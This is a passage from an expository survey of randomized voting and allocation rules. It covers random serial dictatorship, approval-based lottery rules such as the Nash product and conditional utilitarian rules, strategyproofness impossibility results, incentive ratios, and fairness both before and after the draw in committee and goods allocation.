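| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| One person from each pair | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The new scheme is better for all four people, whatever their utilities. It is also strongly strategyproof. Everyone has a 1/2 chance of getting an object whatever they report, so a lie can only change how that chance is split between a and b. Someone who prefers a gets it with probability at least 1/4 if they say so, and at most 1/4 if they claim to prefer b.

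Schemes with the three properties can differ here only in how they treat even splits. If they also ignore people's names, they can differ only in one number, the chance that each person gets their favourite, which can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2.

The gain is larger in bigger groups. If 100 people compete for two objects and 50 prefer each, everyone's chance of getting their favourite rises from about 1.5% to 2%. The gains therefore range from negligible, as in the example with ε, to about a third.

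### Conditions that single out the random order

Basteck found conditions that restore uniqueness for any number of people and objects. They apply to the lottery over whole assignments, and not just to each person's chances. Besides ex post efficiency and equal treatment of equals, a scheme must meet one of these requirements:

- Probabilistic monotonicity. Suppose ballots change, but nobody moves a new object above the one that a certain assignment gives them. That assignment must not become less likely.
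- Strong strategyproofness and a weak form of non-bossiness. Suppose someone swaps two neighbouring objects on their ballot and their chance of some object stays the same. Every assignment that gives them this object must then keep its probability.

The four-person scheme with ε violates both requirements. Consider the assignment that gives b, a, e and d to persons 1 to 4, and suppose person 3 swaps a and c on their ballot. Person 3 still ranks e first and is as likely to get it as before, so either requirement implies that the assignment's probability must not change. Under random serial dictatorship, it stays at 1/8. Under the new scheme, it falls from 1/8 + ε/24 to 1/8, because the ballots no longer trigger the adjustment.

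Probabilistic monotonicity implies strong strategyproofness. Basteck points out that the two are equivalent when voters have strict preferences over all outcomes, which makes his theorem a counterpart to the random dictatorship theorem.

Non-bossiness does not single out random serial dictatorship if it applies only to people's chances, meaning that nobody can change another person's chances without changing their own. Ben Zaquen and Holzman added this condition and several others that random serial dictatorship satisfies, including anonymity and neutrality. They still found other schemes that meet all the conditions, for instance with eight objects and seven or more people.

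Another way to restore uniqueness is to require that people can easily see why honesty is best. A procedure is obviously strategyproof if, whenever it is someone's turn, the worst outcome of following their honest plan is at least as good for them as the best outcome of departing from it. Choosing in turn from the remaining objects has this property, because a person who picks their favourite gets it for certain. The property disappears if people submit rankings and a computer then draws the order. Honesty is still the best policy, but an honest person might come last and get their last choice, while a liar might come first and get their second choice. Basteck notes that Amsterdam collects rankings in this way to assign pupils to secondary schools.

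In *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, Pycia and Troyan (2024) proved that with equal numbers of people and objects, every obviously strategyproof procedure that is ex post efficient and anonymous gives the same lottery over assignments as random serial dictatorship. This is true even of procedures that look quite different from random serial dictatorship. In one of their examples, person 1 may take x or y, or pass. If person 1 passes, person 2 may take y, which leaves z for person 1 and x for person 3. If person 2 also passes, person 3 may take any object, and if that object is z, person 1 chooses between x and y. When the organizers assign these roles at random, each assignment is exactly as likely as under a random order.

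### Looking for a better scheme

Whether a better scheme exists depends on how many people and objects there are. One scheme improves on another if it never gives anyone a worse lottery by stochastic dominance and sometimes gives someone a better one. Ben Zaquen and Holzman found schemes with the three properties that improve on random serial dictatorship in two situations:

- There are at least two more people than objects.
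- There are at least four people, and more objects than people.

Nobody yet knows whether any such scheme exists when there are equal numbers of people and objects, with at least five of each, or when there are at least four people and exactly one fewer object than people. For example, we don't know whether five flatmates dividing five rooms could do better than choosing in a random order while keeping all three properties.

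Basteck and Ehlers showed where not to look. A scheme is boundedly invariant if a person who changes their ranking only below some object cannot affect anyone's chance of getting that object. When each person is to receive an object, no strongly strategyproof and boundedly invariant scheme improves on random serial dictatorship. The four-person scheme with ε does improve on it, so it must violate this condition. If person 3 swaps a and c, both of which they rank below b, person 1 loses the extra chance of b. (The example with four people and two objects is outside the theorem, because two people get nothing.)

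There is also less to gain from using another rule in large markets. Pycia and Troyan cite a 2011 result by Qingmin Liu and Marek Pycia for markets in which each person is a small part of the whole. In the limit, as these markets grow, every strongly strategyproof scheme that is ex ante efficient and treats equals equally gives people the same chances as random serial dictatorship.

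## Can every voter be guaranteed a share?

When a group votes on a single outcome, majority rule can leave 49 of 100 voters with nothing. Uniform random dictatorship gives each of n voters control of 1/n of the probability, but it can miss compromises. Approval ballots seem a promising way to avoid both problems, because they show which compromises voters would accept.

On an approval ballot, each voter marks the alternatives they find acceptable. Researchers usually assume that voters care only about whether the winner is an alternative they approve, so a voter's utility is the total probability of those alternatives. Weak and strong strategyproofness are then the same condition, and so are ex ante and cardinal efficiency, as with the two-level ballots in the earlier proof.

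### Three guarantees and three rules

The literature uses several guarantees, of which these are the most common:

- Positive share: every voter has a utility above zero.
- Individual fair share: every voter has a utility of at least 1/n.
- Group fair share: for any group of k voters, the alternatives that at least one of them approves have a total probability of at least k/n.

Suppose 99 voters approve only a and one approves only b. A coin toss between a and b gives everyone an individual fair share, but group fair share requires a to have probability 99/100. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) notes that a lottery satisfies group fair share exactly when it can be divided into n equal parts, one per voter, each containing only alternatives that its voter approves.

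Positive share is a very weak requirement. If the probabilities are shares of a pool of donations, it means only that every donor likes at least one charity that receives money. Without that guarantee, a donor has little reason to join the pool.

Three rules show what is possible:

- The utilitarian rule picks the alternative with the most approvals, and draws evenly if several are tied.
- The conditional utilitarian rule gives each voter 1/n of the probability. It spreads this evenly over whichever of the voter's approved alternatives have the most approvals overall.
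- The Nash product rule picks the lottery that maximizes the product of the voters' utilities.

Consider an election with five voters and four alternatives:

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, c |
| 2 | a, d |
| 3 | b, c |
| 4 | b, d |
| 5 | a |

Three voters approve a, and two approve each of the others. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, voters 1, 2 and 5 each put their fifth on a, voter 3 splits a fifth between b and c, and voter 4 splits a fifth between b and d. The Nash product rule puts probability only on a and b, so the product of utilities is p(a)³p(b)², which is highest when p(a) is 3/5.

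| Rule | a | b | c | d | Utility of voters 1 and 2 | Utility of voters 3 and 4 | Utility of voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nash product | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

### What each rule gives up

The utilitarian rule is efficient because it maximizes the sum of utilities. It is also strategyproof, because approving an alternative you dislike, or withdrawing approval from one you like, cannot increase the total probability of the alternatives you like. So on approval ballots an anonymous and neutral scheme can be both efficient and strategyproof, which the earlier theorem on ties rules out when voters may submit any weak ranking. But the utilitarian rule gives voters 3 and 4 nothing.

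The conditional utilitarian rule is a version of random dictatorship in which the drawn voter breaks ties in favour of the most popular alternative. It satisfies group fair share by construction, and *Fair mixing* shows that it is also strategyproof. A voter's own 1/n already goes entirely to alternatives they like, so a lie could help only by redirecting other voters' shares. Neither kind of lie does this to the voter's benefit, because others may move their shares away from a liked alternative if the voter stops approving it, and towards a disliked one if the voter approves it.

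However, the rule is not efficient. In our election, it gives c and d a probability of 0.1 each. Moving these amounts to a and b leaves voters 1 to 4 as well off and raises voter 5's utility from 0.6 to 0.7.

Random serial dictatorship is also strategyproof and satisfies group fair share, but it wastes more, giving c and d a probability of 1/6 each in this election. *Fair mixing* proves that random serial dictatorship never yields more total utility than the conditional utilitarian rule, and in some elections every voter prefers the latter. The conditional utilitarian rule is also easy to compute, and its inefficiency is modest in small groups. With 27 voters, no other lottery can raise everybody's utility by more than about 42%. The possible gain grows in larger electorates, at worst in proportion to the cube root of the number of voters.

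The Nash product rule is efficient and fair. Both its fairness and a later result on lying rest on one inequality. If p is the Nash lottery and q is any other lottery, then

u₁(q)/u₁(p) + u₂(q)/u₂(p) + … + uₙ(q)/uₙ(p) ≤ n.

If the sum were larger, shifting p slightly towards q would increase the product of utilities. Now suppose q picks alternative x with certainty, and consider any k voters who all approve x. Each has utility 1 under q, so the sum of 1/uᵢ(p) over these k voters is at most n. Their average utility under p must then be at least k/n. This guarantee is called average fair share. The conditional utilitarian rule fails it in our election: voters 3 and 4 both approve b, so their average utility must be at least 2/5, but the rule gives them an average of only 0.3.

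But the Nash product rule is manipulable. Suppose voter 1 claims to approve only c. The rule now picks a and c with probability 1/3 each and b and d with probability 1/6 each. (The inequality confirms this, since the sum of 1/uᵢ over each alternative's supporters is exactly 5.) Voter 1 really likes both a and c, so the lie raises their utility from 3/5 to 2/3. It works because the rule no longer counts a toward voter 1's utility and so gives more probability to c, while a still gets substantial probability because voters 2 and 5 approve it.

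### From a fair share to any share at all

Each rule lacks exactly one of efficiency, strategyproofness and fairness. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2005) proved in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* that no anonymous and neutral rule can have all three in large enough elections, if fairness means individual fair share. Their 2003 working paper version reports the same conflict if fairness instead means that every voter does at least as well as with an alternative chosen uniformly at random.

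They conjectured that no efficient and strategyproof rule could guarantee even positive share, but did not know whether anonymity and neutrality were needed. *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* (Duddy, 2015) proved another impossibility theorem and proposed group fair share, calling it proportional share. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) then confirmed the conjecture and strengthened all the earlier theorems.

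| Fairness condition that conflicts with efficiency and strategyproofness | Anonymity and neutrality | Voters | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fair share (2005) | assumed | at least 5 | at least 17 |
| Positive share | assumed | at least 5 | at least 4 |
| Positive share (2021) | not assumed | at least 6 | at least 4 |

The theorem in the middle row has a remarkably short proof, which uses our election and one other. Suppose voter 4 really approves a and b, and everyone else votes as before:

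| Voter | Voter 4 is honest | Voter 4 lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c | a, c |
| 2 | a, d | a, d |
| 3 | b, c | b, c |
| 4 | a, b | b, d |
| 5 | a | a |

If voter 4 is honest, swapping the names b and c only makes voters 1 and 4 trade ballots, so b and c must have the same probability. Voter 3 approves only these two, so positive share requires both to have some chance of winning. Voter 4 therefore sometimes ends up with c, which they don't approve.

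If voter 4 lies, the ballots are the same as in our original election. Swapping c and d there only makes voter 1 trade ballots with voter 2, and voter 3 with voter 4, so c and d must have the same probability. As we saw, giving both a positive probability is inefficient, so neither can win. The winner is then always a or b, both of which voter 4 approves, whereas if voter 4 had voted honestly, c might have won.

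In elections with at most four voters or at most three alternatives, any lottery over alternatives that are not Pareto-dominated is efficient. The conditional utilitarian rule never picks a dominated alternative, so it meets every condition in these elections. *Fair mixing* shows that the rule also meets every condition in elections of any size if the alternatives lie on a line and each voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. This is the case, for example, when flatmates are choosing a temperature and each accepts a range.

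### How a computer dropped the symmetry conditions

The short proof relies on symmetry in both elections. Without anonymity and neutrality, a scheme might avoid the conflict by favouring some voters or alternatives. Brandt and colleagues ruled this out with a SAT solver.

Such a solver works with true-or-false variables, so the researchers first had to remove the probabilities. Efficiency and positive share depend only on which alternatives can win. Strategyproofness also depends on how likely each one is to win, so they replaced it with a much weaker condition: if a voter can guarantee that an approved alternative wins by lying, honesty must already guarantee it. This forbids only lies that raise a voter's utility to 1, so the resulting theorem is stronger than one that assumes full strategyproofness.

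Schmidtlein (2021), in a presentation on *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, explains how the search became manageable. With four alternatives there are 15 possible ballots, so six voters can form 15⁶ profiles, or about 11 million. Each profile has 15 possible sets of winners, which makes about 170 million variables. Assuming anonymity and neutrality reduces the number of variables to 33,000.

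The researchers then dropped the two assumptions one at a time. With anonymity alone, about 77,000 variables were enough for the solver to find a contradiction, which involved only 81 profiles. To drop anonymity as well, they took these 81 profiles with the voters in every possible order, which gave about 870,000 variables, and the solver still found a contradiction. The final proof uses 386 profiles.

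It starts from this election:

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | a | b | a, c | b, c | a, d | b, d |

Voters 1 and 2 approve one alternative each, so a and b must both have positive probability. But c and d cannot both have positive probability, because moving equal amounts from c and d to a and b would help voters 1 and 2 and hurt nobody. So either d has zero probability, or d has positive probability and c has zero.

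Suppose d has no chance, and let voter 3 approve b as well as a and c. Voter 3 could guarantee an approved winner by going back to the original ballot, so d must still have no chance. Now b Pareto-dominates c, since everyone who approves c also approves b, and voters 2 and 6 approve b but not c. The winner must therefore be a or b. If voter 3 then stops approving c, the winner must still be a or b, because voter 3 could guarantee one of them by approving c again.

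The proof continues in this way, changing one ballot at a time and narrowing down the possible winners. After 191 profiles, it returns to the original election and contradicts the assumption that d had no chance. A second chain, with another 195 profiles, rules out the case in which d has a chance. Each step is simple, and a patient reader can check them all by hand.

### Excluding people from what they reject

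One way around the impossibility is to exclude people from outcomes they did not approve, which organizers can sometimes do. A club can turn members away from meetings they said they could not attend, and a cable company can block channels a subscriber did not ask for. Voters who falsely reject an alternative they like then lose access to it if it is chosen, so they have less reason to lie. *Fair mixing* calls a scheme excludable strategyproof if no voter can gain by lying when people can enjoy only the alternatives they claimed to approve.

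The egalitarian rule satisfies this condition. It maximizes the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on. Suppose voter 1 approves a and b, voter 2 approves only b, and voter 3 approves only c. The rule gives b and c probability 1/2 each, so every voter has utility 1/2.

If voter 1 claims to approve only a, the rule gives each alternative a probability of 1/3. Voter 1 likes both a and b, so the lie raises their utility to 2/3. But if the organizers exclude voter 1 from b, the lie leaves them with only 1/3.

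The egalitarian rule is also efficient and gives everyone an individual fair share. A lottery that evenly mixes one approved alternative for each voter gives everyone at least 1/n, and the egalitarian rule never gives the worst-off voter less than this lottery does.

The drawback is that the rule ignores how many voters cast the same ballot. In the election with 99 supporters of a and one supporter of b, it tosses a coin, just as it would with one supporter each. A voter whose ballot matches another voter's therefore gains nothing by voting. This may be acceptable if a club must offer every member some essential training, but it is hard to defend when a city divides its budget.

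The Nash product rule takes into account how many voters hold each view, but it is not excludable strategyproof, because a voter can sometimes gain by approving an alternative they dislike. *Fair mixing* constructs an example with 860 voters and reports a computer-generated one with 36. In 2023, Brandl and colleagues still listed as an open question whether any efficient scheme with group fair share can prevent such lies.

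### How much can a lie gain?

Another response is to accept that some lies pay and to limit how much. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, measure this with the incentive ratio. It is the highest possible value, over all elections, voters and lies, of

(the voter's utility after lying) / (the voter's utility after voting honestly).

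A scheme is strategyproof exactly when its incentive ratio is 1. In the example above, voter 1's lie under the Nash product rule has a ratio of 10/9.

Aziz and colleagues proved that the incentive ratio of the Nash product rule is 2, so nobody can more than double their utility by lying. The proof uses the inequality from earlier. Suppose a lie more than doubled one voter's utility. Then:

1. The n ratios of new to old utility add up to at most n, and the liar's is above 2. The ratios of the other n − 1 voters therefore add up to less than n − 2, and their average is below 1 − 1/(n − 1).
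2. When numbers have a given average, their product is highest if they are all equal. So the product of these n − 1 ratios is below (1 − 1/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹, which is less than 1/e, or about 0.37.
3. But a single ballot, honest or not, cannot reduce the product of the others' utilities that much. Applying the same inequality to the Nash lottery for an election without the voter shows that adding one ballot divides this product by less than e.

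The last two steps contradict each other, so no such lie exists.

Under the Nash product rule, a voter can nearly double their utility by lying. Suppose nine voters approve only a, eight approve b, c and d, and three others approve a and b, a and c, and a and d respectively. The rule gives a about 57% and splits the rest evenly, so the voter who approves a and b has a utility of about 0.71. If this voter claims to approve only b, the rule picks a with probability 55% and b with probability 45%, which raises the voter's utility to 1. The lie works because the eight voters who approve b, c and d are indifferent among them, so the false ballot moves their whole share to b. In larger elections built the same way, the ratio of the voter's utility from lying to their utility from voting honestly approaches 2.

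Can any other fair rule do better? Aziz and colleagues show that none of the following has an incentive ratio below 2:

- schemes that satisfy average fair share
- schemes that maximize a sum of the form h(u₁) + … + h(uₙ), where h is increasing and strictly concave, meaning that each extra bit of utility counts for less than the one before
- schemes that are anonymous, neutral and efficient, satisfy group fair share, and don't change their result when everyone withdraws approval from an alternative that had no chance

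The second item includes rules that are almost utilitarian, such as the one with h(u) = u⁰·⁹⁹⁹. The utilitarian rule has a ratio of 1, but even a slight preference for equality raises the ratio to at least 2.

Other fair rules do much worse. The maximum payment rule picks the alternative with the most approvals, gives it a share of 1/n for each supporter, removes those voters and repeats. Suppose 47 voters approve a, three approve a and b, 48 approve b and c, and two approve only c. Alternative b has 51 supporters and a has 50, so b gets 51%, a gets 47% and c gets 2%. If one of the last two voters claims to approve a as well, a and b tie. If the tie-break favours a, then a gets 51% and c gets the other 49%, which raises the liar's utility from 0.02 to 0.49.

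Under this rule and the fair utilitarian rule, the ratio grows in proportion to the number of voters. Under the egalitarian rule, it grows in proportion to the number of alternatives. The fair utilitarian rule is efficient, satisfies group fair share and never lowers an alternative's probability when that alternative gains a supporter. Preventing the most obvious perverse effects therefore does not prevent large gains from lying. The Nash product rule sometimes lowers the probability of an alternative that gains a supporter, although Brandl and colleagues found only small violations.

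The guarantee for the Nash product rule also covers groups, so no group can more than double every member's utility by lying. It still holds if voters report any concave utility function over lotteries instead of approving alternatives.

Even so, a factor of 2 can turn an even chance into certainty. In experiments by Aziz and colleagues, at least one voter could gain by lying under the Nash product rule in almost every sampled election, though never by much. The practical argument for the rule is that a voter would need to know other people's ballots to find a lie that helps, and a small gain may not be worth the trouble.

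### Making consensus an equilibrium

The rules so far use only approvals, which don't show whether a voter likes a compromise almost as much as their favourite or barely accepts it. In the earlier example with 100 voters, half rank a first, half rank b first, and everyone values c at 0.9. Hylland's theorem implies that no strategyproof and unanimous scheme can choose c. Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons give up strategyproofness and try to make agreeing on c an equilibrium, where no voter gains by changing only their own ballot.

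In the simplest version, each voter names a favourite and a consensus alternative. If everyone names the same consensus alternative, it wins. Otherwise, the organizers draw a ballot at random and choose the favourite named on it. If all 100 voters name c as the consensus, each gets utility 0.9. Anyone who names something else triggers the draw, which gives them an expected utility of only 0.5. A voter who dislikes the proposed consensus can always refuse it and keep their 1/n chance of deciding the outcome.

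This gives every voter a veto, so one person can block a compromise that 99 others want. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020), by Heitzig, Simmons and a co-author, proposes a scheme called MaxParC that allows partial agreement. Voters rate each alternative from 0 to 100. A voter who rates an alternative 30 counts as a supporter if fewer than 30% of voters withhold their support from it. The organizers then draw a ballot at random and choose the most widely supported of the alternatives that the drawn voter supports.

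Suppose 40 voters want a, 40 want b and 20 want d. Each voter values their favourite at 1, the first 80 also value c at 0.9, and all other values are 0. Random dictatorship gives each of the 80 a utility of 0.4. If they all rate c at 21 instead, exactly 20% of voters withhold support, so all 80 ratings count. Then c wins with probability 80%, which is worth 0.72 to each of the 80, and d keeps its 20%. If one of the 80 drops out, 21% withhold support, so the other 79 ratings no longer count and all 80 voters are back at 0.4.

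The paper shows that such an agreement is even a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning no group of voters can change their ballots together so that every member gains. This can fail when several separate groups each have their own possible compromise, because some members of different groups may prefer to make a deal with each other. The paper conjectures that under quite general conditions a weaker equilibrium still leads to a broad consensus.

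Unlike random dictatorship, these schemes depend on voters coordinating. In the simplest version, if two voters refuse to name c, no single voter can bring about the consensus, so failing to agree is also an equilibrium. Voters also need some idea of how much support a compromise has to choose a good rating for it.

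## Can the drawn outcome itself be fair?

Suppose two equal-sized groups of voters elect a committee of two. One group approves only a₁ and a₂, and the other approves only b₁ and b₂. The organizers could toss a coin and give both seats to the winning group, or they could give each group one seat. Either way, each group gets one seat on average. But after the coin toss, half of the voters approve of nobody on the committee.

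When only one alternative can win, the drawn outcome cannot be fair to two opposed voters, because one of them must get nothing. A committee has several seats and a bundle can hold several goods, so designers can require every outcome the lottery might produce to be roughly fair, in addition to requiring fairness of the lottery itself.

### One table, many lotteries

Designers usually work in two steps. They first choose a table of probabilities, such as each candidate's chance of being elected, and then a lottery over actual outcomes that produces these probabilities. In the example, each candidate has probability 1/2, and two quite different lotteries produce this table:

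| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both seats to one group | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ |
| One seat each | a₁, b₁ | a₂, b₂ |

If people add up the values of what they get, their expected utilities depend only on the table of probabilities. Designers can therefore choose whichever lottery with that table gives the fairest outcomes, without affecting fairness before the draw.

For committees, one simple method is to lay the candidates end to end on a line, giving each a length equal to their probability of being elected. The total length is the number of seats. The organizers draw a random number between 0 and 1, mark that point and every point a whole number further along, and elect the candidates under the marks. With the order a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂, this always gives each group one seat. If the probabilities of neighbouring candidates add up to 2.4, two or three of them always win seats.

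*Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (2026) studies this kind of rounding when each voter approves an unbroken stretch of the line. It starts from a core-stable table, meaning that no group could use its proportional share of the seats to choose candidates that all its members would prefer. Every committee drawn is then core-stable too. If a group could improve on the committee in this way, each member would gain at least one approved candidate. Rounding lowers each voter's number of approved candidates by less than one, so every member would also be better off than under the table, which contradicts the table's core stability.

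A core-stable table always exists for approval ballots in general, but *Maximum Flow is Fair* (Suzuki and Vollen, 2024) describes the existence of core-stable committees as a major open problem.

### Nearly envy-free bundles

When people divide several goods, an outcome is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if removing one good from the envied person's bundle would end the envy. Letting people take turns choosing goods always gives an EF1 outcome. But drawing the order at random does not make the lottery envy-free, because with one good per person this is random serial dictatorship, which is not envy-free.

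Aziz, Freeman and colleagues, in *Best of Both Worlds*, achieve both kinds of fairness at once. Their paper extends work that Freeman, Shah and Vaish published in 2020. They start with the probabilistic serial rule, under which people eat their favourite remaining goods at equal speed, and then look for a suitable lottery. Suppose two people have these values:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
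| Person 1 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 90 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

They share a until time 1/2. Person 1 then eats b while person 2 eats c, and they share d at the end. The organizers record what each person eats in each unit of time:

| | First unit of time | Second unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | half of a, half of b | half of b, half of d |
| Person 2 | half of a, half of c | half of c, half of d |

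For each unit of time, each person receives one of the goods they ate during that unit. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem implies that a lottery with the right probabilities always exists. Here, a coin toss decides whether person 1 gets a and b while person 2 gets c and d, or person 1 gets b and d while person 2 gets a and c.

These outcomes are EF1 because anything that people eat in the second unit of time was also available during the first. Each person therefore likes their own first good at least as much as the other's second good. With more goods, the same is true of their second good and the other's third, and so on. Removing the other person's first good therefore ends any envy.

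The choice of lottery can affect whether the drawn outcome is fair. The organizers could produce the same table by tossing one coin for a and d together, but person 2 might then get only c while person 1 gets the other three goods. If person 2 valued b at 4 instead of 3, this outcome would not be EF1, because even without a, person 1's bundle would be worth 6 to person 2, compared with 5 for c.

### What efficiency rules out

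The probabilistic serial rule is ex ante efficient, but this takes only rankings into account. Aziz and colleagues also considered efficiency conditions that use people's actual values:

| Before the draw | After the draw | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly envy-free, ex ante efficient | EF1 | achieved |
| Strongly envy-free | EF1, and no other outcome is a Pareto improvement | impossible |
| Envy-free in expected value | EF1, and no lottery is a Pareto improvement | impossible |
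| Strongly envy-free, cardinally efficient | no condition | impossible |
| Envy-free in expected value | EF1, and no other outcome is a Pareto improvement | left open |
| Envy-free in expected value, cardinally efficient | envy-free after adding one good to one's own bundle and removing one from the other's | achieved |

Two people are enough to prove each impossibility. For the first, suppose there is one large good and three identical small ones. Person 1 values the large good at 7 and each small one at 1, and person 2 values them at 4 and 2. Strong envy-freeness gives each person an even chance of the large good. When person 2 gets it, EF1 requires that person 1 get at least two small goods. But trading two small goods for the large one would make person 1 better off and person 2 no worse off.

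The other two proofs use two goods, which person 1 values at 1 and 2 and person 2 values at 1 and 3. EF1 requires each person to get one good. Suppose person 1 gets the better one. A lottery that gives person 1 the lesser good and a half chance of the better one is worth the same to them, and it raises person 2's expected value from 1 to 1.5. Ruling out such improvements requires always giving person 2 the better good, but then person 1 envies person 2.

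But strong envy-freeness requires splitting both goods evenly, which is worth 1.5 to person 1 and 2 to person 2. Giving person 1 the lesser good and a 1/3 chance of the better one would raise person 1's value to 5/3 without changing person 2's.

The last row of the table comes from choosing probabilities that maximize the product of expected utilities.

### Committees that represent groups

If n voters fill k seats, a group of n/k voters is large enough to deserve one seat. Suppose five voters approve a, b and c, four approve only d, and there are three seats. Electing the candidates with the most approvals fills the seats with a, b and c, so the four voters get no candidate they approve, although three voters are enough to deserve a seat.

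Extended justified representation rules this out by requiring that whenever at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of them approves ℓ members of the committee. The case ℓ = 1 is called justified representation.

The obvious lottery draws a voter and elects that voter's favourite committee. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting* (Aziz, Lu and colleagues, 2023) shows that it satisfies a committee version of group fair share, but the committee drawn may represent only one voter. The lottery can also be unfair before the draw. If there are two seats, one voter approves only *a* and another approves *b* and *c*, then *a* wins only half the time, even though electing *a* and *b* would give each voter one seat.

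They therefore also require that each voter control k/n of a seat, unless the voter approves too few candidates to use it, and that voters with identical ballots be able to pool their shares. They find a lottery that satisfies both this condition and group fair share, and that always draws a committee satisfying extended justified representation. Each voter starts with k/n of a seat. Candidates whose supporters can together contribute a whole seat join every committee, which is enough to satisfy extended justified representation. Voters then use what remains of their shares to give other candidates they approve a chance of being elected.

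Suzuki and Vollen strengthened the guarantee before the draw. The expected number of elected candidates that a group likes must be at least the number of seats its members could pay for, if they spent their budgets only on candidates they approve and no candidate cost more than one seat. Consider an election with two seats:

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | a | a, b | a, b | c |

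Each voter is entitled to half a seat, so voters 1 to 3 are together entitled to one and a half. Electing a for certain and tossing a coin between b and c meets the guarantee. The Nash product rule, which satisfies group fair share when there is a single winner, also elects a for certain, but elects b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3. This gives voters 1 to 3 only 4/3 seats in expectation instead of 3/2.

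Suzuki and Vollen proved that their guarantee is compatible with stronger versions of extended justified representation after the draw. *Fair Lotteries for Participatory Budgeting* (2024) extends this approach to public projects with different costs.

### Committees when voters may lie

Electing the candidates with the most approvals is strategyproof, but it can leave large groups unrepresented. Rules that represent groups tend to reward voters who hide their support for popular candidates. Under proportional approval voting, for example, each voter contributes 1 point to a committee for the first member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. If three voters approve a, b and c and two approve a, b and d, the rule fills three seats with a, b and c. But if one of the last two voters claims to approve only d, the rule elects a, b and d.

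Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, shows that no deterministic rule avoids this conflict, even under very weak conditions:

- Proportionality: if at least n/k voters approve only c, and any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common, c must win.
- Weak efficiency: the rule never elects a candidate whom nobody approves if it can fill the committee with others.
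- Strategyproofness: a voter cannot leave approved candidates off the ballot and thereby keep every approved member they already had and gain another.

No rule satisfies all three if there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters that is a multiple of the number of seats. Peters added weak efficiency in 2020 to fix a gap in the original proof.

A computer found the core of the proof, which covers the case of three voters, three seats and four candidates, so every committee leaves out exactly one candidate.

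| Row | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | c | d | b |
| 2 | a, b | a, c | d | b |
| 3 | b | a, c | d | a |
| 4 | b | a, c | c, d | a |
| 5 | b | a | c, d | c |
| 6 | b | a, d | c, d | c |
| 7 | b | a, d | c | d |
| 8 | b | a, d | a, c | d |
| 9 | b | d | a, c | a |
| 10 | b | c, d | a, c | a |
| 11 | b | c, d | a | c |
| 12 | b | c, d | a, d | c |
| 13 | b | c | a, d | d |
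| 14 | a, b | c | a, d | d |

In row 1, c and d must win, so the rule leaves out either a or b, and we can label them so that it leaves out b. In row 2, voter 2 could get both a and c elected by dropping a from the ballot, so strategyproofness requires that both also win when voter 2 votes honestly. In this small case, strategyproofness also requires d to win whenever one voter approves only d and nobody else approves d, even if other ballots overlap. So a, c and d win in row 2, and the rule leaves out b again.

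In row 3, b and d must win. If a won as well, voter 1 could gain in row 2 by dropping a, because both a and b would then win instead of only a. So a does not win in row 3. Repeating these two steps leads to row 14, where voter 3 likes a and d but gets only a. By dropping a, voter 3 returns to row 1 and gets both a and d, which contradicts strategyproofness.

Electing the candidates with the most approvals satisfies all the conditions when there is one seat, or when there are two seats and an odd number of voters. For three or more seats, it is an open question whether the conditions conflict for every large electorate, including those whose size is not a multiple of the number of seats.

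Electing a random voter's favourite committee is strategyproof and satisfies group fair share before the draw. But a scheme that draws at random among deterministic strategyproof rules cannot guarantee that the committee drawn is proportional and weakly efficient. Every rule in the mixture would have to be strategyproof, proportional and weakly efficient, and Peters proved that no deterministic rule is all three. The theorem does not settle the case of schemes under which a voter can gain by lying in some draws but never on average.

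Another conflict arises before the draw. Suzuki and Vollen proved that no strategyproof committee scheme can always pick a lottery that is efficient among those satisfying their guarantee. Suppose there are two seats, and each of ten voters approves a shared candidate and one candidate of their own. Efficiency gives the shared candidate one seat for certain, so the ten personal candidates compete for the other. At least one voter's candidate has a chance of 1/10 or less, so this voter expects at most 1.1 approved members. If the voter claims to approve only their own candidate, the shared candidate still wins a seat, and the guarantee raises the chance of their own candidate to at least 2/10, so they expect at least 1.2 approved members.

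With a single winner, the conditional utilitarian rule avoids this problem. For committees, Suzuki and Vollen generalize it to a rule that maximizes total utility subject to their guarantee. This rule is excludable strategyproof, like the egalitarian rule for a single winner.

### Using reports without rewarding lies

*Randomized Strategyproof Mechanisms with Best of Both Worlds Fairness and Efficiency* (Sun and Chen, 2024) cites a proof that for goods, too, no strategyproof deterministic rule can guarantee the fairness property EF1, even with two people and five goods.

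*Truthful and Almost Envy-Free Mechanism of Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Bu and Tao, 2024) avoids this problem by making the table of probabilities independent of the reports. With two people, each has an even chance of getting each good, whatever they report, so lying cannot change their expected value. The mechanism uses the reports only to choose a lottery whose outcomes are EF1.

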